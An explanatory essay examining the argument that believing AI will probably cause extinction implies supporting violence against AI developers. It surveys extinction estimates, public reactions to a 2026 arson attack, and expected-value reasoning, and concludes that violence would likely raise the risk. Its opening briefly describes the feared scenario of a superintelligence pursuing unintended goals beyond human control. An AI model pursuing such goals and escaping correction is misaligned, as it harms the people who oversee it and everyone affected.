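# Does a high estimate of AI extinction risk imply support for violence?

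## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

Many AI researchers, company heads and campaigners think AI could cause human extinction, and some think it probably will. They worry mainly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended, and if it pursued others, humans might be unable to stop it. Most people who hold this view campaign for laws and treaties or work on making AI safer.

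A recurring argument holds that anyone who sincerely believes AI will probably kill everyone should support sabotage or violence against the companies building it. Critics of people who worry about AI make this inference far more often than the worriers do, and the critics have different purposes in making it.

### Extinction estimates

An extinction estimate is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction. The slang term is "p(doom)", which goes back at least to a 2009 blog comment and became common in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. People use the slang more loosely, so two people who quote the same number may hold very different views. Some include futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Some consider only this century, while others set no time limit. Some assume that superintelligence gets built, while others account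 for the chance that it never does.

Even allowing for that, the estimates vary enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, says above 95%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says at least 99.9%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said 70–80% in April 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Yann LeCun said less than 0.01% while he was chief AI scientist at Meta.

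Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two estimates of the risk in 2024. His own impression was above 50%, but his estimate was 10–20% once he considered everything, including what other people think. Popular accounts tend to report only the higher one. For instance, the May 2026 essay *On AI Doom* reports that Hinton "personally puts it at 50%". It also says the median AI researcher is "above 10% (and rising)", which the best-known survey does not support.

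That survey went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered in the autumn of 2023. Its organisers worded the question about extinction or a comparable disaster in three ways, and the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and so promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies to worries about wording that it assigned the versions at random and could compare the answers. That is a fair way to check one wording against another, but it can't show how people who declined, like Dietterich, would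 have answered.

People who work on catastrophic risk tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, organisers polled attendees before a summit for leaders of that field, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine of the 59 said 70% or more. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and attributed most of the danger to disempowerment. The median doesn't represent the opinion of AI experts in general, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely take jobs preventing it. In a forecasting tournament that asked both subject experts and practised forecasters about AI extinction by 2100, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

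### Violence, sabotage and lawful force

"Violence" here means physical force, or the threat of it, by private persons against people or property. Sabotage is violence against property and systems, such as computer networks. Many activists would reserve the word "violence" for attacks on people, partly because English has no other good word for those.

*You can't trust violence*, an April 2026 post by an advocate of reducing AI risk, argues that "violence" should include attacks on property. It says many people already use the word that way, so a movement that damages property will look violent to them however it defines the word. It adds that attacks on property escalate, because the law commonly lets owners use force to defend what they own, and that some attacks, especially arson, are hard to carry out without endangering people. The post excludes graffiti because it holds that violence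 must involve force.

Lawful force means force that a state uses or threatens under published rules, including to enforce a treaty. Some participants in the debate regard this as violence too, distinguished only by legal procedure. Yudkowsky partly agrees. His April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with a libertarian joke about taxes ultimately resting on a gun, then insists on a distinction between "two different shapes of violence". Using separate words for the two does not settle whether the moral difference is real, but it avoids classifying a person who wants a treaty with inspectors and penalties as a supporter of firebombs by definition alone.

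### How the inference took shape

The current dispute dates from March 2023, when TIME published Yudkowsky's essay "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down". He asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful models. He wanted states to enforce the ban, if necessary by airstrike on a rogue data centre. The essay came up at a White House press briefing. It called for force only by governments, but many readers wondered what he would accept if governments did nothing.

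Later in 2023, an anonymous poster on a web forum whose regulars constantly discuss AI risk asked why violence was a taboo subject. The poster wrote that people like Yudkowsky dislike hearing that their rhetoric hints at violence, yet "it does seem like violence is the logical conclusion of their worldview". The poster's idea of violence was broader than attacks on people and included coordinated cyberattacks.

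Dozens of replies followed, nearly all hostile, and in answering them the poster built up a stronger case than the original question contained. It has four parts:

- Extinction is the worst harm there could be, because morality itself comes from humanity and would end with it. If preventing that does not justify violence, nothing does, and then it becomes hard to see how anyone can defend the enforcement of ordinary laws.
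- The violence need not be likely to work. Against a stake this large, even a small chance of success is worth taking, as a matter of expected value (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability).
- Nor does it have to stop AI. If a treaty or a technical solution might arrive in time, then anything that slows the companies down gives it longer to arrive.
- The developers' good intentions do not excuse them. People do not easily forgive a drunk driver who runs over a child, though the driver meant no harm.

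This is about the strongest version of the argument, and refuting one part of it does not refute all the rest. But the poster slipped in claiming that any action with some chance of success is worth pursuing for someone who puts the probability of extinction at exactly 100%. Someone who really holds that estimate must think that no action has any chance of success. The inference works only for someone whose estimate is high but who thinks something can still lower it.

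For some time, the argument circulated mostly among people who already followed AI risk. It reached a much wider public after a Molotov cocktail hit the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts the attack.

Within days, the online newsletter The Dossier published *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, which makes the inference in its most sweeping form. The article asks, if the threat is truly existential, "what moral framework permits you to only write strongly worded op-eds"? It blames utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most good overall, and attributes that view to most effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. It states the principle as "The larger the harm, the more extreme the justified response" and concludes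 that the people who expect extinction have built "an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action".

The Dossier says that a consistent utilitarian whose estimate is "even modestly non-trivial" would face the same alarming arithmetic as one whose estimate is very high. Taken literally, that includes the median AI researcher, whose estimate is 5%. If Amodei's 25% counts as an extinction estimate, and if he reasons as a utilitarian, the argument implies that he should support violence against his own company. Hardly anyone would accept that. The estimate alone therefore can't justify the inference, which must depend mostly on the moral theory and on the assumption that violence would help.

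On 13 April an essay from the newsletter Campbell Ramble drew a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers; the site frontpage has a copy of the thread. The essay's headline, "The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence", sums up the inference. One commenter, who said he had been making the point for years, wrote that anyone who really believed Yudkowsky "would be taking direct action against a clear and present danger". That wording suggests a short argument from self-defence: people may use force against someone who is about to kill them, AI developers are about to kill everyone, and so people may use force against AI developers. This argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, which makes it harder to dismiss than The Dossier's version, since most people who reject utilitarianism still believe in self-defence. Yudkowsky posted a rebuttal the same day,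 13 April.

### A call to act, a charge of insincerity, a charge of danger

Some people in this dispute accept that if you believe AI will probably cause extinction, you should support violence against AI developers. They disagree about what to conclude from this.

Someone can use the argument as a call to act, telling people who believe the risk is high that they should therefore fight. Almost nobody says this in public. The closest examples come from sympathetic readers thinking aloud, such as one who commented on the post *Terrorism is bad actually*. This reader, who had long followed the AI-risk debate and had once been a small donor to MIRI, imagined that international cooperation was hopeless and the danger imminent. Violence might then change nothing in the long run, the reader wrote, "but could it buy a month or two of normalcy for your loved ones?" The possible benefit here is a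 month or two of normal life, rather than the survival of the species that the anonymous poster offered in 2023, but the harm to the victims is the same.

Even the 2023 poster denied calling for violence and complained only that refusing to discuss it looked inconsistent. Another participant in that discussion said he had heard people claim that the argument followed from someone else's views, but had never heard anyone make it sincerely. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as several participants noted, anyone who favoured violence would have good reason not to say so on a public website.

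The charge of insincerity is far more common. It uses the same conditional to argue that people who warn about extinction but don't turn to violence must not believe their own warnings. *You can't trust violence* complains of hearing for years that "If you really thought AI could kill everyone, you'd be bombing AI companies". The Hacker News commenter makes a similar charge. When others objected to his remark about direct action, he explained that he was not advocating any; he thinks that warning about AI is "performative" and that people take it too much at face value. People who make this charge generally don't want anyone bombed. They want listeners to stop taking the estimates seriously, and they cite the lack of bombings as proof that the estimates are insincere. Someone in the thread replied by asking whether a person who thinks that risky virus research endangers millions must therefore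 become a terrorist, or whether the rule applies only to AI.

The charge of danger is that the belief licenses violence that other people might commit, so the public should reject it, or its holders should at least lower their voices. The Dossier makes this argument and predicts more attacks until the movement explains what it would do if persuasion failed. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), published on 1 May, describes "AI doomers" so convinced of humanity's destruction that they "have begun visiting violence" on technology companies. The plural makes the violence sound like the work of a group. The Dossier calls the attackers the movement's followers, but the only link it documents for the man arrested over the firebomb is a statement by the campaign group PauseAI that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages.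 The Dossier also concedes that investigators had not confirmed a motive.

Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* makes a milder charge. It argues that AI leaders should be open about the risks of their technology while avoiding "doomerism". Apocalyptic talk might push a few unstable people towards violence even if the inference from belief to violence is mistaken, since people often act on bad arguments. Refuting the inference would therefore answer The Dossier's complaint about logic, but not Tech Policy Press's worry that the rhetoric could cause violence.

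None of this bears directly on whether AI will kill everyone. Even if The Dossier had proved that the belief licenses violence, the belief might still be true, and asking people to drop it for that reason would mean asking them to ignore a danger because of how some of them might react. Critics also charge that the people giving the warnings do not mean them, and that the warnings persuade others thoroughly enough to make them attack. Both charges could be true of different people, but a critic who levels both at the same person has to choose. The Dossier more or less drops the charge of insincerity. It allows that the movement's condemnations of violence "come off as sincere", but says that they leave the logic untouched.

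Public advocates of caution almost unanimously condemn violence. In November 2025, after someone associated with the protest group Stop AI reportedly threatened OpenAI employees, PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence. The forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces its statement. Stop AI alerted security staff at the major AI companies. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for", and Stop AI denied any involvement.

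*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence would backfire because frightened executives would speed up AI development and governments would gain an excuse to crush the movement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who put his own estimate at 70% in September 2025, goes further in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He considers violence ineffective, and says that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". A critic might dismiss the first argument as tactical, since it would no longer apply if violence became effective, but that objection doesn't apply to Mowshowitz's public position.

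It is harder to know what such people say privately. One participant in the 2023 discussion claimed to have talked with several members of the community who conceded, after some persuasion, that they would take drastic action if it were sure to work, but would never admit this publicly because of the effect of saying so. This is hearsay from an anonymous account, and it concerns a hypothetical in which success is guaranteed.

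## Which premises does the inference need?

A hypothetical in which success is guaranteed takes for granted most of what the inference has to prove. The inference starts from a forecast and ends with a verdict on how people should act. It needs several premises in between, and the people who make the argument rarely state them. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI will probably cause human extinction.
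2. A particular act of violence would lower the probability of extinction (the effectiveness premise).
3. No peaceful option would lower it as much.
4. No moral constraint forbids the act. A moral constraint is a rule against some kinds of act, such as killing, that holds even when the act would bring about more good.
5. The person deciding is in a position to know all this.

Therefore, that person should support the act.

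The list leaves out a principle that most people would accept: if an act meets all of these conditions, and the reduction in risk is worth the harm, then the person should support it. Someone could object that the act would only be permissible, since it would probably mean decades in prison and people are rarely morally required to sacrifice that much. But AI executives would still have reason to worry if violence against them were permissible. With the principle added, the argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. If any premise is false, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

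People who reject the conclusion reject different premises. LeCun rejects premise 1. Yudkowsky accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he says the critics' reasoning goes wrong at "its very first step", the assumption that unlawful violence could prevent the destruction of the world. *You can't trust violence* also denies that violence is a realistic way to stop AI. Mowshowitz rejects premises 2 and 4. Anyone who thinks a treaty would work better than a firebomb rejects premise 3. Some people who answered the anonymous poster in 2023 rejected premise 5, saying nobody knew enough to predict what such an act would do.

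Rejecting one premise doesn't mean accepting the others. After Yudkowsky's essay appeared, some readers asked whether he meant that terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. According to one commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replied that he had said no such thing and linked to an essay called "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

### Which act, and what counts as support?

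Premise 2 has to be about a particular act. The claim that some imaginable violence would lower the risk doesn't support the inference if nobody can carry out that violence, or if people actually commit a different kind.

A debate from April 2026 shows how easily people lose track of this. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Liron Shapira argued with John Alioto, an independent AI engineer who thinks Yudkowsky's language about airstrikes was a call for violence. Near the end, Shapira brought up Sarah Haider, who had been arguing about the subject on social media. He attributed to her the view that anyone with a high extinction estimate would naturally call for violence, or at least condone it. Alioto called this "an absolutely valid argument". When Shapira explained that the argument was about condoning attacks like the one on Altman's home, Alioto said he categorically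 rejected it.

They had spent most of the hour discussing airstrikes that states might use to enforce a treaty, so Alioto probably had those in mind when he first agreed. He could consistently accept the argument for airstrikes and reject it for the other act. The extinction estimate is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from another premise.

The word "support" is also ambiguous. It can mean carrying out an attack, calling for one or praising one afterwards, and these may affect the risk differently. Someone might believe that an attack had delayed a dangerous project but that praising it in public would ruin the chances of a treaty. That person would have a reason to keep quiet, or even to condemn the attack. Anyone using the argument therefore has to establish premise 2 for the kind of support they are asking for.

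### Why the forecast isn't enough

Premise 1 doesn't imply anything about violence without the other premises. In 1945, many people feared that if every country acquired nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. Yudkowsky points out that these people didn't attack the owners of uranium-mining companies to show how worried they were. They worked for international controls instead. Attacking a mine owner would not have removed countries' incentives to acquire the bomb.

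In another example from *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he asks how certain parents must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. Whether the threshold is 10% or 99.9% makes no difference, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* complained that no attacker would recognise himself in the puppy analogy. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, but someone who attacks Altman presumably thinks that Altman is helping to cause the danger and that getting rid of him would gain time. The commenter suggested replacing the puppies with cigarette smokers, or with nuclear power plants that a crusader against cancer decides to bomb.

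I think the complaint is fair, but the improved example still supports Yudkowsky. Smoking causes cancer, but killing smokers wouldn't cure the child. Similarly, even if Altman contributes to the danger, it wouldn't necessarily shrink without him, because that depends on who would replace him and how everyone else would react.

People may overlook this because they think a more awful act is a more powerful one. They assume a truly desperate person would stop at nothing, so when someone stops short of murder, they conclude that the person isn't desperate. Yudkowsky replies that desperation doesn't make an ineffective act work, however much the person is willing to sacrifice.

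The Dossier asks what the movement would do if persuasion failed, which bears on premise 3. People who expect extinction might well conclude that no peaceful option works, but the failure of peaceful options is poor evidence that violence would work. Similarly, a patient whose chemotherapy has failed has a reason to look into other treatments, but the failure doesn't show that any of them will work.

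### The arithmetic

Naive expected-value reasoning means choosing whichever act has the best estimated outcome, with no allowance for moral rules, for bias in the estimates or for indirect effects. The Dossier seems to have something like this in mind when it writes that, for a consistent utilitarian, "the math starts generating conclusions" that ought to alarm people. It never does the maths, which is short:

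value of the act = (p0 − p1) × V − H

Here p0 is the probability of extinction if nobody commits the act, and p1 is the probability if somebody does. V is the number of lives that extinction would end, and H is the number of people the act itself kills. The risk difference, p0 − p1, is positive if the act makes extinction less likely and negative if it makes extinction more likely.

Let V be 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive, and suppose that an attack would kill 10 people. One person puts the probability of extinction at 0.90 and thinks the attack would raise it to 0.901, perhaps because of the public reaction. The risk difference is −0.001, so this person expects the attack to cause 8 million deaths in addition to the 10. Another person puts the probability at 0.05 and thinks the attack would lower it to 0.049. That person expects the attack to save 8 million lives, minus the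 10. The first person thinks extinction is far more likely, but the formula supports the attack only under the second person's estimates.

A tenth of a percentage point is an enormous effect for a single attack to have in either direction, and I chose it only to keep the arithmetic easy. A smaller effect would shrink the totals but not change the sign of the risk difference, so each person would still reach the same conclusion using the formula as before, unless the effect were too small to outweigh the 10 deaths.

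Shapira usually gives 50% as his probability that AI will have put the world on an irreversible path to ruin by 2050, but he often says 10–90% to avoid sounding precise. He need not be just as vague about violence, because the size of the estimate doesn't settle the matter. If he thought an attack would add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, the expected loss would be 8 million lives whether he started from 10% or 90%.

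The formula is reliable only if p1 reflects everything that would follow from the attack. A naive reasoner is likely to count the months of work a company would lose but forget how the police, voters and rival companies would react. If the forgotten effects are harmful, the estimate of p1 will be too low, and the formula can support an attack that makes extinction more likely. Most opponents of violence think an attack would have that effect.

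The formula also makes the attack look better than it should, because it compares the attack with doing nothing. Premise 3 requires a comparison with the best peaceful alternative. Suppose the person who starts at 0.05 could lower the probability to 0.048 by campaigning for a treaty, but only to 0.049 by attacking. The attack would then save 8 million fewer lives in expectation than campaigning, even though it would be better than doing nothing.

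### High estimates and high stakes

A higher estimate of extinction risk raises the maximum benefit of reducing it, because an act can at most bring the risk to zero. The maximum is 400 million expected lives at an estimate of 5% and 7.2 billion at 90%. But we can't tell from the estimate how much a given attack would reduce the risk, or whether it would reduce it at all.

A high estimate also limits how much someone can expect an attack to raise the risk. Someone at 90% can't expect a rise of more than 10 percentage points, while someone at 5% could expect one of up to 95. This may be the sensible intuition behind the inference. A dying patient might accept an operation that would be reckless for a healthy person, because the patient has less to lose. But there must still be some reason to think the operation would help, and the inference likewise needs some reason to think an attack would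 lower the risk.

The stakes, V, multiply the risk difference whether it is positive or negative, so high stakes magnify the harm from a backfire as much as the benefit from a success. The anonymous poster argued that the stakes make even a small chance of success worth taking, but the same reasoning would make even a small chance of doing damage worth avoiding.

Counting future generations doesn't help the inference, because it makes the expected gain or loss from an attack larger without turning one into the other. Suppose extinction would prevent a thousand future lives for every person now alive, and that these count as much as present ones. V rises from 8 billion to about 8 trillion. The person at 90% who expected a loss of 8 million lives from the attack now expects a loss of 8 billion, and the person at 5% who expected it to save 8 million now expects it to save 8 billion.

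The poster's point about morality ending with humanity might mean that V is infinite. The 10 deaths would then make no difference to the calculation, which would make killing people easier to justify. But any act that made extinction even slightly more likely would also be infinitely bad.

Few people would claim to know exactly what an attack would do, but the formula can include that uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks an attack has a 40% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.001 and a 60% chance of raising it by the same amount. The attack has a good chance of helping, but on average it raises the probability by 0.0002, which amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths.

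### When doom seems nearly certain

The poster is mistaken about people who are exactly 100% certain of extinction, but the claim could still hold for people who are nearly certain. If almost nothing can save humanity, an attack can hardly make things worse, so any act with a non-zero chance of success seems worth trying.

To see where this goes wrong, split the risk difference into two parts. An attack might prevent an extinction that would otherwise have happened. Call the chance of this r, for rescue. Or it might ruin a future in which humanity would otherwise have survived. Call the chance of that s, for spoiling. Then:

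p0 − p1 = p0 × r − (1 − p0) × s

Since p0 is the probability of extinction without the attack, someone could set it at exactly 1 and still hope that the attack would work. The second part would then disappear, because an attack can't reduce humanity's chance of survival if that chance is already zero. But this person would have to be certain that no treaty or technical discovery could save anyone without the attack, and that their own reasoning was right.

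One participant in the 2023 discussion asked the poster where someone almost certain of doom thinks the remaining hope lies. The participant allowed that violence might make sense to a person whose hope rests on terrorists halting AI research, but questioned the sanity of anyone who held that view. If the hope rests instead on an international agreement, or on companies taking the danger more seriously, violence endangers the only hope left.

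Someone could put the probability of extinction from AI at 99%. They might also think that an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an extinction that was otherwise coming, and a 1 in 20 chance of wrecking whatever would have saved humanity in the remaining 1% of cases. By the poster's rule, the attack is worth trying because its chance of preventing extinction is not zero. But on these estimates, it raises the probability of extinction by about 0.0004, an average loss of about 3.2 million lives.

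Critics are right that a higher estimate of extinction risk makes the case for an attack stronger if r and s stay the same. At an estimate of 50%, an attack reduces the risk only if r is larger than s. At 5%, r has to be more than 19 times s, while at 99% it only has to be more than about a hundredth of s.

But two people with very different estimates probably won't agree on r. Yudkowsky thinks that if one company or executive dropped out, others would carry on. That would make extinction harder to prevent and an attack on any one of them less useful. Many of the arguments that push people's estimates towards 100% are also reasons to think r is tiny.

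Yudkowsky has also warned against reasoning that we might as well assume a plan will work, since everyone dies if it fails. People who make one such assumption tend to make another at the next obstacle. If a plan rests on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, it has one chance in a thousand of working, however necessary each assumption felt.

The formula leaves out when extinction happens, so it doesn't capture a better argument for violence that is available to people who have given up hope. Delaying extinction by one day would give 8 billion people a total of about 22 million extra years of life. To a naive expected-value reasoner, that would easily outweigh 10 deaths. Yudkowsky says that shutting down 5% of AI research would leave everyone dead "after slightly more time", and he treats this as a failure. But someone who has given up on saving the world could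 still value the delay, so the objection that an attack would not save the world doesn't answer their argument.

Such a person still needs a version of premise 2, namely that the attack would postpone extinction. If it instead frightened companies or governments into reaching superintelligence a day sooner, people would lose the same 22 million years of life.

### What the critics get right

Suppose that some act of violence would lower the risk of extinction. Its expected benefit equals its harm when it lowers the probability by H divided by V. With 10 deaths and 8 billion lives at stake, that is 1.25 in a billion. A naive reasoner who thought that killing 10 people would lower the probability of extinction by two in a billion would therefore have to approve of the killings.

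Even an attack that killed a million people would need to lower the probability of extinction by only 1 in 8,000 to be justified under this formula. The Dossier's complaint about a missing ceiling is therefore more or less right about people who rely on the formula and think violence lowers the risk. The formula has no rule against murder, and the number of deaths it allows grows with the benefit the killer imagines.

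This also exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's reply, which is mainly that violence would not save the world. An attack with a one in a hundred million chance of saving the world almost certainly won't save it, but the formula still justifies the attack because the expected gain of 80 lives exceeds the loss of 10. For the formula to rule out violence, violence must have no effect at all or make things worse. Yudkowsky does make the stronger claim in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he says that futile outbursts of violence have already harmed his cause. Against a naive expected-value reasoner, that claim matters much more than his point about the puppies.

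However, the critics' point also applies to people with very low estimates. If someone puts the probability of extinction at 2%, the largest possible reduction is 16 million times the break-even figure. At 0.01%, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, it is still 80,000 times that figure. If someone with that estimate reasoned naively and became convinced that a particular killing would slightly reduce the risk, the formula would imply that they should support it.

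Few people reason this way. Most would refuse to kill 10 strangers for an improvement of two in a billion, because they think killing is wrong or don't believe anyone could have measured such an improvement.

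## Would violence lower the risk of extinction?

Nobody has measured how an attack on an AI company affects the probability of extinction, and nobody is likely to. People who argue about whether violence would lower the risk therefore reason from how the AI industry works and how violence has affected other causes.

### Replacing people and companies

Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay gives the fullest argument that violence can't work. If a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth, then one built in Iceland is as dangerous to Californians as one built in California, so a ban helps only if it applies everywhere. He holds peaceful measures to the same standard. When politicians asked him about their proposal for a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a rule against exporting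 AI chips to countries without similar laws. An attack on a single building falls even further short of this standard than a national ban does.

He then argues that the industry replaces whatever it loses. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the company down, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its unneeded chips, because Nvidia can't meet demand. And if the researcher about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different discovery a few months later.

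In these examples, a position became vacant without violence, and AI development continued. An attack could at most create the same kind of vacancy, and it would also cause a backlash.

Yudkowsky says that activists in many other causes get results roughly in proportion to their efforts. If they stop one coal-fired power station, the world warms slightly less. But stopping 5% of AI research, he argues, would only postpone everyone's death, not save 5% of humanity. The delay would also be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and removing some of them slows progress by less than their share of the total.

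By a rough estimate, violence would delay superintelligence only briefly. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and somebody permanently removes 5% of the world's AI research. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the delay would be a little over three months. If progress depended on the square root of their number, so that doubling them sped it up by only about 40%, the delay would be about a month and a half. No lone attacker could remove anything like 5%, and most of the people affected would find new jobs.

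Still, a month and a half is more than nothing, so Yudkowsky's comparison with killing puppies to cure a child's cancer doesn't quite fit. A closer comparison is a treatment that shrinks the tumour for a week but might get the child removed from the trial of a drug that could cure her. Whether to give it depends on how much the week is worth and how likely she is to be removed.

The enormous salaries that companies pay the best researchers show how much those researchers are worth to a company racing others, not how hard it would be for the field to replace them. If one of them disappeared, their company might fall behind while the field as a whole barely slowed.

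A better reply to Yudkowsky is that violence could deter people from building AI. One commenter on his essay guessed that an attacker might reason this way: people build AI for money and prestige and don't want to die violently, so a visible attack makes the work less attractive. This argument doesn't depend on the victims being irreplaceable, because an attack can also frighten people who weren't targeted. But the people who scare most easily would leave first, and they may include many of those who worry most about the technology. Bolder colleagues would replace them and work under better security. Frightened executives might also rush development. Nobody knows whether fear would slow the industry overall.

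### What would a delay be worth?

The best objection to Yudkowsky is that violence could gain time even if everything he says about replacement is true. The anonymous poster wanted that time in 2023 for a treaty or a technical solution. Yudkowsky can't easily deny that time has value, since he himself proposes a treaty to hold AI back, and treaties take time to negotiate.

But the same attack that buys the time might make it harder to use. Suppose that a month's delay raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a treaty, that a treaty would give humanity a 50% chance of survival, and that without one it has almost none. These figures imply an extinction estimate of about 95%. If an attack buys a month but reduces the chance of a treaty from 10% to 9%, it costs half of one percentage point:

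1% × 50% = 0.5 percentage points

The attack therefore lowers the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points overall, which amounts to 32 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. To break even, it would have to gain five months instead of one, or the chance of a treaty would have to fall by no more than 0.2 points, from 10% to 9.8%.

The numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 40% chance of survival without a treaty. The treaty then adds only 10 percentage points, so making it one percentage point less likely lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 points, which exactly cancels the gain from the month's delay. This person's extinction estimate is about 59%. So if both people agree on how good a treaty would be and how much the attack would damage its chances, the one more worried about extinction has the stronger reason to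 oppose the attack, contrary to the inference from a high extinction estimate to support for violence.

If someone thinks a treaty is impossible, they won't expect an attack to reduce the chance of one, so on these figures the attack would lower the risk of extinction. But they must also believe that the attack would delay the whole field by a month, and that safety researchers could work as effectively after it as before. An attack on one company might delay only that company, and if that company was more careful than its competitors, the delay could increase the risk by putting a less careful one in the lead.

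### How violence could spoil the time it buys

*Terrorism is bad actually* argues that societies punish political violence on purpose. Nearly everyone thinks their own cause is the most important, so if violence worked, people would use it for every cause. To prevent this, people who had sympathised with a cause turn against it after an attack, and they listen more closely to the victims.

Yudkowsky also argues that condemning the attack only partly protects a movement. If leaders could escape all blame by denouncing violence, they could send assassins and denounce them afterwards. A sensible public therefore penalises any faction that seems to benefit from violence, whatever its leaders say. The penalty hurts peaceful campaigners who had nothing to do with the attacker, and they are the people most likely to win a treaty.

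Violence could make safety research harder by damaging the trust it depends on. Outside researchers need AI companies to let them study and audit models, and employees need to be able to speak up when they notice something dangerous. A company that fears an attack has a reason to shut outsiders out and treat worried employees as security risks, and a company that already disliked scrutiny has an excuse to do the same. If governments then start to treat AI safety as a matter for the security services, officials will make more of the decisions in secret.

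Violence would also make legal protest harder. Police could justify watching campaign groups, and banks and venues might refuse to deal with them. Legislators might cancel meetings with anyone whose cause had been publicly linked to arson.

Opponents of violence also predict that it would wreck international cooperation, because China's government does not tolerate violence by private groups and would stop engaging with any movement linked to it. This argument is less convincing, since governments negotiate treaties with each other and China's interest in a treaty presumably depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Violence would more likely harm cooperation through each country's domestic politics, if politicians who might have sponsored a treaty decided that the subject had become a political liability.

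These mechanisms are all plausible, but they are predictions by people who want to discourage attacks. One reader objected that a violent faction would probably break from the mainstream and announce it publicly, so the mainstream might lose very little. Other movements offer some evidence about who is right.

### What violent campaigns have achieved

The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

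Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolence has two advantages. More people are willing to join a campaign if they don't have to kill anyone. And a government that attacks unarmed crowds tends to lose support, whereas it can easily justify using force against people who are shooting at it. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolence to persuade more soldiers and police to change sides, but it had no statistically significant effect on large-scale defections.

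The 53% success rate for nonviolent campaigns is probably too high. Campaigns that governments crush at the start often leave few records, and Stephan and Chenoweth call their absence from the data the study's major limitation. The comparison may also understate how well violence works, because people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance. Stephan and Chenoweth controlled for how democratic each country was, but that can't account for every difference between the violent and nonviolent campaigns.

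The bigger problem with applying the 26% figure to AI is the scale of the conflicts behind it. Most of the violent campaigns came from a database of civil wars that includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. People who worry about AI have no army, so the figure is weak evidence of what someone with a firebomb could achieve.

Terrorist groups are a closer match, and they have succeeded much less often. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. They achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. Including limited successes raises the rate to 17%.

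Abrahms made several choices that made terrorism look more effective. He counted partial successes as successes, and he credited terrorism even where something else, such as a peace process, might have contributed. For comparison, he cites a study which found that economic sanctions worked 34% of the time, and many experts consider sanctions barely effective.

Hezbollah achieved two of the three successes by driving foreign forces out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and again in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka from 1990, but the Sri Lankan government had decisively won the war by 2009.

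The groups' choice of targets mattered most. The groups behind all three successes mostly attacked military or diplomatic targets, while those that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives. Abrahms counts businesses as civilian targets, so a group that mostly attacked AI companies would fall into the category that always failed.

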